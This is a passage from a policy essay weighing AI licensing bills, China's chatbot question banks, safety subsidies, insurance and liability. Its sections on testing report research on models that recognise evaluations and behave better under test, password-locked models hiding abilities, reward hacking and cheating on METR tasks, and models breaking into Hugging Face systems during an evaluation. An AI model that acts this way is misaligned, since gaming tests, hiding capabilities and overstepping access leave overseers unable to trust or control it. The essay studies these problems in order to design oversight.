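MONITOR comes closest to drug approval, since developers cannot release a model until the government consents. FRONTIER puts more of the burden on the government. The version introduced in July let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). It also drew on the idea of licensing companies on how they manage risk. A new under secretary would license independent organisations to assess developers' practices and how they respond to the risks they detect (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). Trahan's revisions go further in that direction, with wider incident reporting and audits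 of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Anthropic's draft puts the heaviest burden on the government. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Only that department could then act to suspend the model, and it would have to ask a federal judge to do so. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though he too thought it weaker than FRONTIER. A court hearing protects a company from an arbitrary order, but the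 harm could occur before the government had assembled its evidence.

Requiring approval only for release would also not have covered the best-known incident of 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. SAFE deals with part of this problem by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. But rules on internal or external deployment cannot make the tests safe, so a licensing law needs separate rules on how developers contain models during testing.

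Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, partly because it would let regulators limit how fast capabilities grow. Its weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, while the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once. That sequence is defensible, because an agency can order a halt much sooner than it can build a testing service, but early orders would have to rely on whatever tests already existed.

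Lawmakers also disagree about who should run the tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) identifies this as the main dispute over a separate Senate draft, which would let companies challenge a block in federal court. Private testers could expand faster than a government agency, but a tester paid by the developer may be reluctant to fail its models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be quicker and more independent than a new private industry. It also warns that a testing requirement can be only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI systems. If the law lets a release go ahead when CAISI misses its deadline, a small budget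 will weaken the requirement by allowing models to be released before testing is complete.

A bill can make testing compulsory without requiring a licence. A proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before deploying a model, developers would have to take part in the tests and hand over code, training data or model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The proposal would require only participation, so a model with a poor score could still go on sale. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, requiring companies to get authorisation to develop advanced models as well as approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful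 AI in the US*.

### Approval without a statute

None of these proposals is law, but the federal government already has some influence over releases. In May 2026 CAISI was testing models under voluntary agreements, and the White House was considering a wider review that would not necessarily stop a release. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

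The government showed the following month that it could impose consequences by other means. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June because of restrictions under US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. This helps to reconcile Tam's description of federal safeguards as largely voluntary with the view of Hashim and colleagues that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. No statute requires approval, but developers that saw Anthropic lose nearly three weeks of sales have good reason to wait for it.

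This arrangement has serious defects as a licence. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign users, so they are an awkward tool for judging whether a model is safe to use at home. Without a published standard, a company cannot know what it has to achieve, and the public cannot tell whether officials stopped a model for its test results or for some other reason. The administration's Super Intelligence Force has added to these informal demands by giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

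### China's question banks

In China, test results are already part of getting permission to offer a chatbot to the public. Under rules from 2023, providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from the national committee for cybersecurity standards, explains how to assess a service. The committee later based a national standard on it, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The figures below come from the 2024 document.

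The provider first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including threats to the political order, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or commercial secrecy. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Two further banks hold at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and the other of questions it should answer. In samples of at least 300 questions from each, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

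Without the last requirement, a provider could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything remotely sensitive. The samples are also large enough that chance has little effect on the scores, since a score of 90 percent on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

However, that margin applies only to the questions in the bank, which the provider writes, and the provider may also assess its own service. As a partial remedy, officials were also putting their own questions to models, the *Financial Times* reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024).

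A pass shows that a service usually avoids a known list of unwanted answers when someone asks in a known way. Most of the list concerns what a chatbot says to the public, so a pass reveals little about whether a model can find flaws in a power company's software. Average refusal rates are also a poor guide to deliberate misuse. A model that refuses 95 percent of forbidden requests meets the standard, but if each rewording has an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tries 20 versions has a 64 percent chance of getting an answer. That might be tolerable if the answer is an offensive remark, but a single answer explaining how to grow a pathogen could be enough to cause serious harm.

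### When the test measures the wrong thing

A test score can be misleading because the test was badly designed, the developer gamed it, or the model behaves differently when it is being tested. These causes need different remedies, but critics of testing often treat them as one problem.

Poorly designed safety tests can mislead a regulator even if everyone is honest. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each model's results on standard benchmarks into a single score for general capability, then checked how closely safety benchmark scores correlated with it across many models. Several correlated very closely, including popular tests of truthfulness and moral judgement. A developer could therefore raise its score on these tests by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. Other tests, such as one of social bias, correlated much less with capability.

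The models in that study are now several generations old, so its correlations can't be assumed to hold for current ones. The method is still useful because a regulator could cheaply run the same check on any indicator it planned to use. A later review suggests that the underlying problem has persisted. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks for evidence that each measures what its name implies. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks included a statistical test or uncertainty estimate when comparing models. A licensing authority that adopted one of the others could approve one model and refuse another because of random variation in their scores.

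Even a well-designed test covers a finite number of things. Holmström and Paul Milgrom later extended the hidden-action model to several tasks, and showed that agents move effort towards the tasks the principal can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to an AI system trained against a score. Quality has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. Let wᵢ be the true importance of dimension i, rᵢ the weight the score gives it, and λ the degree to which the score drives the system's behaviour. The system then acts as if a tested dimension had importance λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, and an untested one only (1 − λ)wᵢ.

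Suppose a system has two equally important dimensions, only one of which is tested, with w = r = 1, and quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. Effort should be split evenly between them. With λ at 0.5, the tested dimension gets 80 percent of the effort and total quality falls by 5 percent. With λ at 0.9, it gets 99 percent and the loss is 23 percent. Wang and Huang prove that some distortion must occur under their assumptions, but the example shows that it may be small. They also argue that the problem grows as systems gain tools, because tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950, so if a fixed share of the pairs matters, the testing budget would have to grow roughly with the square of the number of tools to keep up. A regulator concerned only with catastrophes could concentrate on the few combinations that might cause one, if it knew which they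 were.

### When the developer games the score

The clearest evidence of developers gaming tests comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users choose between the answers of two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also entered identical copies of one of their own models under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069.

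Noise of that size lets a company raise its score by picking the best of many versions. If it submits 27 equally good versions and chance moves each score by a typical 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Meta also gained by entering a different model from the one it released. The Llama 4 entry that reached second place was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the released version ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

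Arena measures what users like, not safety, and a company has less to gain from a leaderboard than from a licence. Both tricks are easy to prevent, though. Researchers register drug trials before they know the results, and an AI regulator could likewise require developers to register every attempt. It could also compare a digital fingerprint of the model it tested with that of the model on sale.

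Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to protect from gaming, because the developer wants a low score. It can get one without falsifying anything, for example by giving the model poor tools or too little time. An outsider who reads the report may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the capability or the developer made little effort to find it.

### When the model behaves differently under test

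Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of such actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the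 researchers altered that reasoning to make the model more aware of a test, and more common when they made it less aware. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

Later system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain similar evidence. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. A licensing authority in Apollo's position would have had little reason to rely on the clean result.

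Suppose that, in the earlier example, a dangerous model recognises half of its tests and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches 40 percent of dangerous models instead of 80 percent, and a pass lowers the chance of danger from 10 percent to only 6.9 percent, rather than to 2.4 percent. Repeating the test may not help, because a model that recognised it the first time will probably recognise it again.

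Even when testers notice that a model has cheated, they may not know how to score the cheating. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours, with cheating counted as failure, to over 270 hours, with cheating counted as success.

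If a licence required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, about a working week, the scoring convention would therefore determine whether that requirement applied. Neither convention is obviously right. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it without cheating, and finding a way around the rules is also a worrying skill. A regulator would do better to set separate limits for capability and cheating than to combine them in a single number.

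### Secrecy, outside testers and the meaning of a pass

Supporters of test-based licences usually propose secret questions to stop developers from training their models on the test, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides for some classified evaluations. But an applicant would find it hard to contest a refusal based on a question it is not allowed to see. Secrecy also does little about a model that can detect a test by its style, even if it was not trained on the questions, as some diesel cars detected the conditions of an emissions test.

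To deal with models that recognise tests, testers can make tests resemble real use, or compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ from the difference between the two. SAFE's government evaluators would be well placed to measure this difference because they would work inside the company and could see the model in internal use before its public release. Outsiders who receive a model for two weeks would have no record of internal use to compare with their test results.

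If developers do not try hard enough to draw out the most a model can do, outsiders can make their own attempt, which is called independent elicitation. They need good tools, a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and permission to train it further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that hid an ability unless the user typed a password, and found that training on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back. This is encouraging, but the models were fairly small, the researchers had created the concealment themselves, and they had good examples to train on. Testers may lack such examples when they look for an ability that no human expert has.

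Independent elicitation also needs people and computers that governments mostly do not have. Hatheway reports that private companies own nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them. There are so few laboratories to cover that a government could afford a capable testing body, but it would have to compete with the industry's salaries.

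The most persuasive reply is that a fail is stronger evidence than a pass. A model that helps a tester design a weapon has shown that it can, even if the test is flawed, but a model that does not help may be incapable, holding back or badly tested. In the example where dangerous models recognise half of their tests, a fail still raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 10 to 31 percent, while a pass barely changes it. The regulator can therefore deny permission after a fail, and require a sound safety plan, a limited first release and later monitoring in addition to a pass. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* summarises, combines continuous testing with independent audits before release.

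Failing the test does not prove that a model is dangerous either. In the original example, with a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models, slightly more than half of the models that fail are safe, because safe models are much more common. Their developers will reasonably ask for another attempt, and a fair licence would allow one after they had fixed the fault or shown that the test was wrong. But the regulator cannot let developers keep trying until they pass, because a dangerous model with a 20 percent chance of passing each time has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. Failures therefore have to stay on the record and count against an eventual pass.

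## The case for paying developers for safety effort

Once a developer has met the conditions of its licence, it has little reason to do more safety work. Spending another $100 million on safety would earn it no further permission. People who favour payment want to reward that extra work, including research on dangers that nobody yet knows how to write rules for.

Safety research is also partly a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. If a developer finds a reliable way to stop models deceiving their users and publishes it, its rivals can use the method for free. Most of the people who would be protected from a catastrophe are also not the developer's customers. A company that considers only its own profit will therefore do less of this research than the public would want. In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel report that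 AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. This suggests that a fairly small payment could increase a developer's safety budget considerably, although we can't tell from this ratio how much safety spending would be enough.

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that tax credits are also politically easier to pass than restrictions, because American legislators who worry about losing a race with China are reluctant to restrict American companies. His main example of what such incentives might achieve is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let its competitors use the design. But Volvo did this without a subsidy, and by Arbel's account decades passed before everyone wore the belts. The example is better evidence that a firm can profit from safety than that its rivals will follow.

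Payment can also influence firms that a state cannot license. Arbel suggests a tax credit for customers, worth perhaps 10 percent of what they spend on a certified AI service. This would give foreign developers a reason to seek certification, much as Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers redesigned products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. The credit would have less effect on a developer that gives its model away, because customers who download the model for free have no spending to claim the credit on.

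### Who would pay, and for what

| Form of payment | Who pays | Indicator | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for safety research | Taxpayers | Research spending | Proposed |
| Tax credit for customers | Taxpayers | Safety certificate | Proposed |
| Refundable deposit | Government pays interest on the developer's money | No safety problem in a set period | Proposed |
| Procurement condition | Government, as a customer | Disclosures, documents and tests | In force, mostly for other purposes |
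| Insurance discount | Insurer | Security controls and audits | Established for cyber risk, not for AI catastrophes |
| Executive bonus | Developer's shareholders | Targets that the board chooses | Precedent in cybersecurity |
| Required share of research spending | Developer | Share of budget or computing power | Proposed; one well-known voluntary pledge |

Reduced liability is a payment too, and California's SB 813 would have offered a form of it to certified developers.

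Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a research credit that would let a developer subtract 25 percent of its qualifying safety spending from its tax bill. The developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (except any that are too sensitive), and maintain a public policy on how its safeguards will keep up with its models. The credit, which remains a proposal, would expire after ten years. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on technology policy, began asking Republicans in March 2025 to include the credit in a budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

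The requirement to spend more each year is meant to ensure that the credit pays for research that would not have happened otherwise, but a firm could meet it by changing the timing of its spending. A developer that alternates between $50 million and $150 million a year would qualify every second year, while one that spends $100 million every year would get nothing, although both spend the same on average. The first developer would collect $37.5 million each time it qualified if the credit covered all its qualifying research, or $25 million if the credit covered only the increase. The proposal does not specify which. The requirement to maintain a public policy is weaker still. Anthropic would probably have met it both before and after it dropped its pledge to pause, because both versions of its policy were public.

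Arbel argues that a safety credit would affect even rich companies, which might not seem to need a subsidy, by changing how they allocate money they already have. He compares it with the tax credit in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which led large drug companies to work on rare diseases they had neglected. Drug regulators could count the new medicines and check that they worked, but there would be no comparable check on the results of the research a safety credit paid for.

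The credit also requires someone to tell safety research from other research, which is hard when many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. Arbel thinks developers would not devise elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies into capability research, because they already have ample reason to fund it and would risk their reputations. But a company could claim the credit without diverting anything, by moving the salaries of engineers who already work on reliability into the safety budget. Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal would make this easier because it includes fields as broad as data privacy and human-AI collaboration.

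*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests a refundable deposit instead. A developer would pay the deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. The refund would therefore depend on a clean record, which is weak evidence that the developer was careful. In the earlier example, the yearly risk was 0.2 percent for a careful developer and 2 percent for a careless one. At those rates, the careful developer would be only 5.3 percentage points more likely to get its deposit back after three years. On a $100 million deposit, being careful would raise the expected refund by only about $5.3 million before interest. Adding smaller incidents to the conditions would make the difference larger, but it would also give developers a reason to hide them.

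### What governments buy

Government purchasing is the form of payment already applied to AI. The General Services Administration, which does much of the US government's buying, introduced a contract clause for language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. The government may test a model for safety, truthfulness, bias and other factors, and may suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must report incidents and changes to the model, and can use audits and certificates to show that their subcontractors handle government data properly (The Legal 500, *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026). The clause applies only when the agency is buying a system that has a language model as a material feature and will receive or produce government data (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*,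 2026).

Real money depends on these indicators, but their main purpose is not to prevent catastrophes. Much of the clause concerns data. Other federal purchasing rules are meant to ensure political neutrality. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) describes a White House memorandum that requires vendors to disclose how they built, trained and modified their models, but exempts national security systems. The Defense Department later issued guidance on documenting truthfulness and ideological neutrality, which may require contractors to answer complaints about a model's output within 15 business days (MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*).

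A customer can also use its buying power to push a developer to be less careful. The first draft of the General Services Administration's clause, in March 2026, would have barred AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of a vendor's discretionary policies. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* connects that draft to a dispute in which the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept a contract allowing any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its safety restrictions, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk and removed it from a federal purchasing schedule.

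Arbel proposes a charter that would give developers with good safety records priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government datasets. Such a scheme could start quickly, but its effect on safety would depend on what the purchasing department wanted from AI at the time.

### Discounts, bonuses and budget shares

Among existing markets, cyber insurance comes closest to paying for safety practices. Insurers ask applicants about controls such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and offer better terms to firms that have them. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with their cyber claims and found that several controls were associated with fewer incidents, most strongly the secure configuration of computers. Multi-factor authentication had a weaker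 association, and firms needed to apply it throughout their systems to get much benefit.

This is only moderate evidence that insurers reward useful things, because the firms described their own controls, and a firm that configures its computers well probably does much else well. Insurers can, however, keep checking their indicators against new claims. If 5 percent of firms with a control and 10 percent of firms without it make a claim each year, an insurer with 500 customers of each kind would see about 25 claims from one group and 50 from the other, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But at the catastrophe rates used above, five careless AI developers would together cause about one catastrophe in ten years, and five careful ones about one in a hundred years, which is too few for an insurer to set a discount. An insurer could learn from more common losses, such as those caused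 by a chatbot's bad advice, but the controls that prevent these may do little to stop the theft of a model.

A company can reward its own managers for safety effort through executive bonuses. The board chooses a target, such as finishing safety tests before a launch, and shareholders pay if managers meet it. Oil and chemical companies have long used safety bonuses, and in 2024 Microsoft announced that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on cybersecurity. For catastrophic risks, however, shareholders have less reason than the public to pay for a demanding target, because they can lose no more than their investment.

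If developers were required to spend a set share of their research budgets on safety, they would pay for the work themselves. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in *Science* for large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. OpenAI had made a narrower pledge in 2023, promising 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. According to Arbel, the team received only 1 to 2 percent. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing the pledge.

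Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the wording would have let safety's share of computing power shrink as the company's total grew. A fifth of the computing power a company has today is only a twentieth of its total once that total has quadrupled. A legal requirement would need to cover future computing power and let an auditor see how the company used it.

### When a subsidy reduces safety or buys nothing

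Economic models can show which subsidies are likely to disappoint. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. The provider invests an amount n in safety training, which helps everyone, and each firm can add k of its own. The firm has a target, k_m, and makes up whatever the provider leaves undone:

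k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general training carries over to the firm's own work. The cost of the firm's safety training is λ, the penalty for doing too little is b, A measures how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents.

Suppose β is 1 and bA/λ is 100, so each firm's target is 10. If the provider contributes 4, the firm adds 6. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to 7, the firm cuts its own to 3 and the total stays at 10. If the government instead halves the firm's cost, the target rises to about 14. A subsidy to the provider raises total safety only when the provider is already doing so much that the firms add nothing. The model assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday errors, so these numbers do not carry over to catastrophes.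 But they show that the safety spending a government pays for could rise while total safety stays the same.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race that can end in disaster. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

A developer's chance of winning is its performance p divided by the total performance of all developers. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are s to 1. A and B measure how productive it is at safety and performance, and α and β measure how well each responds to more computing power. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case everyone bears a loss.

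If developers double their use of computing power without changing how they divide it, s is multiplied by 2^(α−θβ). With α and β both 0.5 and θ at 1.5, a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster would fall to about 88 percent. With θ at 0.5, it would rise to about 91 percent. When the developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power reduces safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β, which means that subsidies do harm when performance grows faster than the ability to make it safe.

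A discount for a single developer can also reduce safety at first. But as the price it pays approaches zero, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100%, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. This result depends on the developer caring only about winning. A developer that also profits from having a better system, or having it sooner, would keep spending on performance. A government would also have to choose the winner and pay for a near-monopoly.

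Subsidising the more careful developer does not always make a disaster less likely. When only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, the subsidy helps if the developer takes safety much more seriously than its rivals. If it is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy can backfire, because a rival that falls behind may cut corners to catch up. Under many assumptions, Jensen and colleagues find it better to subsidise a developer that worries less about the harm a disaster would cause, because that developer would otherwise respond most recklessly to competition.

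They solved the model for many sets of numbers rather than proving these results in general, and nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Their warning applies most directly to subsidies for computing power that a developer can use as it likes. OpenAI has asked for a similar subsidy, a wider semiconductor tax credit that would cover AI servers, data centres and power equipment (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit*). A credit that covers only additional safety research is less dangerous. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheap computing power, but the payer would still need a way to measure that level.

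### Paying private regulators

Governments could also pay the people who check developers. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a market in which AI companies must hire a government-licensed private regulator. A regulator can invest in good detection methods or save the money. Companies see which it chose and then decide whether to take care.

An obvious way to encourage thorough regulators is a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Bova and colleagues compare this with what they call vigilant incentives, under which the government always pays a regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. In their main example the payment is 1.2, thoroughness costs 1, a thorough regulator catches 60 percent of unsafe companies and a cheap one catches none. Their payoff formulas give these net returns to the regulator:

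| How companies behave | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: cheap | Vigilant: thorough | Vigilant: cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails in the last row, where regulation could do the most good. A thorough regulator deters companies from acting unsafely, so it catches nobody and earns nothing. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Under vigilant incentives, the government pays for deterrence, so a thorough regulator makes a profit. A weakness remains in the first row, where companies are always safe and the regulator does better by cutting costs.

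Bova and colleagues also simulate 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers, and vigilant incentives again produce more thorough regulators. Frontier AI has far fewer companies, but the main result does not depend on imitation, because a regulator that anticipates how companies will respond makes the same choice.

The harder assumption is that the government can find out what a regulator missed. This requires much of the expertise the government hoped to hire, and Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs strong government monitoring. In their model, a government agency with the same detection rate as private regulators deterred more unsafe behaviour, but they prefer private regulators mainly because an agency would also slow down companies whose risks are worth taking. They find that excessive regulation matters less when much of the harm would fall on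 outsiders, as it would in a catastrophe. Their results therefore weaken the case for private regulators for the worst risks.

### A fee based on expert opinion

A payer could avoid choosing an indicator by asking experts how dangerous a system is. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Every developer above a certain scale would have to take part and pay a fee for each large training run. The fee would rise with the estimated risk, so developers would pay less for runs judged safer.

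The American government has provided similar cover for nuclear power stations. Trout points out that it set the fees by multiplying each station's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so operators could not earn a lower fee by running a station more safely. He wants to base AI fees on a survey of experts, including the developers. The difficulty is that nobody can later check an answer about a disaster that may never happen, so the survey has to reward honesty without knowing the truth. Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It works like this:

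1. Each expert answers a question, for example whether a model trained with a given amount of computing power has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster within five years.
2. Each expert also predicts what share of the others will give each answer.
3. The agency calculates the actual share that gave each answer, x, and the geometric average of the predicted shares, y. Everyone who gave that answer receives an information score of ln(x/y), which is positive if the answer was more common than people predicted.
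4. Each expert also receives a prediction score. For every answer, the agency multiplies x by ln(the expert's prediction/x), then adds up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less.
5. The agency adds the two scores together and pays the experts with higher totals more.

Suppose 30 percent of the experts answer yes, but everyone predicted 20 percent. Those who said yes get an information score of ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and those who said no get ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. Each expert also loses about 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction, so the totals are about 0.38 and −0.16.

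Experts can expect to earn more by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high usually expects that view to be more common than her opponents expect it to be. She therefore sees her true answer as the one most likely to turn out more common than predicted. This reasoning holds only if she thinks most of the others are answering honestly. Trout would also stop developers from surveying the experts beforehand, since everyone could then copy the published shares.

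Developers have an incentive to understate the risk, so Trout suggests excluding each developer's estimate from the calculation of its own fee, having independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and imposing heavy fines for collusion. But a developer whose estimates affect only its rivals' fees might exaggerate the risk instead.

The method rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy, and they can all make the same mistake. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million at an estimated probability of 0.01 percent, $1 billion at 0.1 percent, and $10 billion at 1 percent. Trout's sample survey question is about a model trained with a certain amount of computing power, and he recommends making the fee depend on that amount. Unless the survey also covered each developer's safeguards, a careful developer would pay the same as a careless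 one of equal size, which is his criticism of the nuclear fees.

Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research through quadratic financing, in which the government adds more to projects that several developers support. The total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. The government would add nothing to $100 million from a single developer, but if four developers gave $25 million each, it would add $300 million, for a total of $400 million. The formula favours research that is useful to the whole industry, but there are so few frontier developers that they could easily agree to support one another's projects, and Trout acknowledges that the formula needs protection against this. Helping developers pay for research that they would all share is a sounder idea than pricing each training run by survey.

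### Paying for what would have happened anyway

Suppose a government offers $50 million to every developer that lets independent experts test its models before release. Ten firms qualify, but seven already allowed such tests and only three start because of the payment. The programme costs $500 million, or about $167 million for each firm that changes. In general, if each firm receives P and a share a of the recipients already met the condition, the programme costs P/(1 − a) for each firm that changes. If nine of the ten had already met the condition, the programme would spend $500 million to change one firm.

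The $350 million that goes to the seven firms still has some value, because some of them might otherwise have stopped the tests later, especially if a competitor was gaining on them. The government could also get better value by setting a stricter condition. If only one firm already met it and five others changed to meet it, the programme would cost $300 million, or $60 million for each firm that changed, even though four firms had turned the money down.

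Paying only for improvement, as the proposed tax credit does, creates other problems. A firm that took care early and stayed at the same level gets nothing, and a firm that expects such a scheme has a reason to delay its safety work. Most frontier developers would also qualify without changing their plans, because their budgets grow so fast that they would spend more on safety than the year before even without the credit.

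Firms that already comply also make a programme look better than it is. Arbel cites the US workplace safety agency's Voluntary Protection Programs, which give sites that meet its standards a flag to fly and a listing on its website. Injury rates at these sites are about 50 percent below their industries' averages, but safe workplaces qualify most easily, so the difference may have existed before they joined. Responsible Care had the opposite problem because dirtier firms were more likely to join. In both cases, comparing members with non-members reveals little about what membership achieved.

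The developers that most worry a government are the least likely to apply for payment. If a developer expects to gain $1 billion by releasing a model two months early, it will turn down an offer of $50 million to delay the release for tests. A licensing requirement would bind it whether or not it accepted. Payment therefore suits work beyond the legal minimum better than it suits the minimum itself.

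Public money may also support dangerous development. If a developer had already planned to spend $100 million on safety research, a 25 percent credit gives it $25 million more to spend on making its models more powerful. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers and using the money for public safety programmes. To identify those developers before any harm occurs, the tax authority would need the same imperfect indicators. If it waits until harm occurs, taking back the credit amounts to a fine that is very small compared with the damage a catastrophe could do.

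## The case for charging for harm and near misses

A court could order a developer to pay for all the damage it caused, which would cost it far more than losing a tax credit. Supporters of this approach would let developers choose their own safety methods and charge them for the results. A developer that expected to pay for every loss would have a reason to prevent losses in any way it could, including ways no regulator had thought of.

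The economist Steven Shavell sets out the theory in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident does. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the firm pays h whenever it causes an accident, however careful it was, so the court needs to observe only the harm. The firm's expected cost is then also x + p(x)h, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society.

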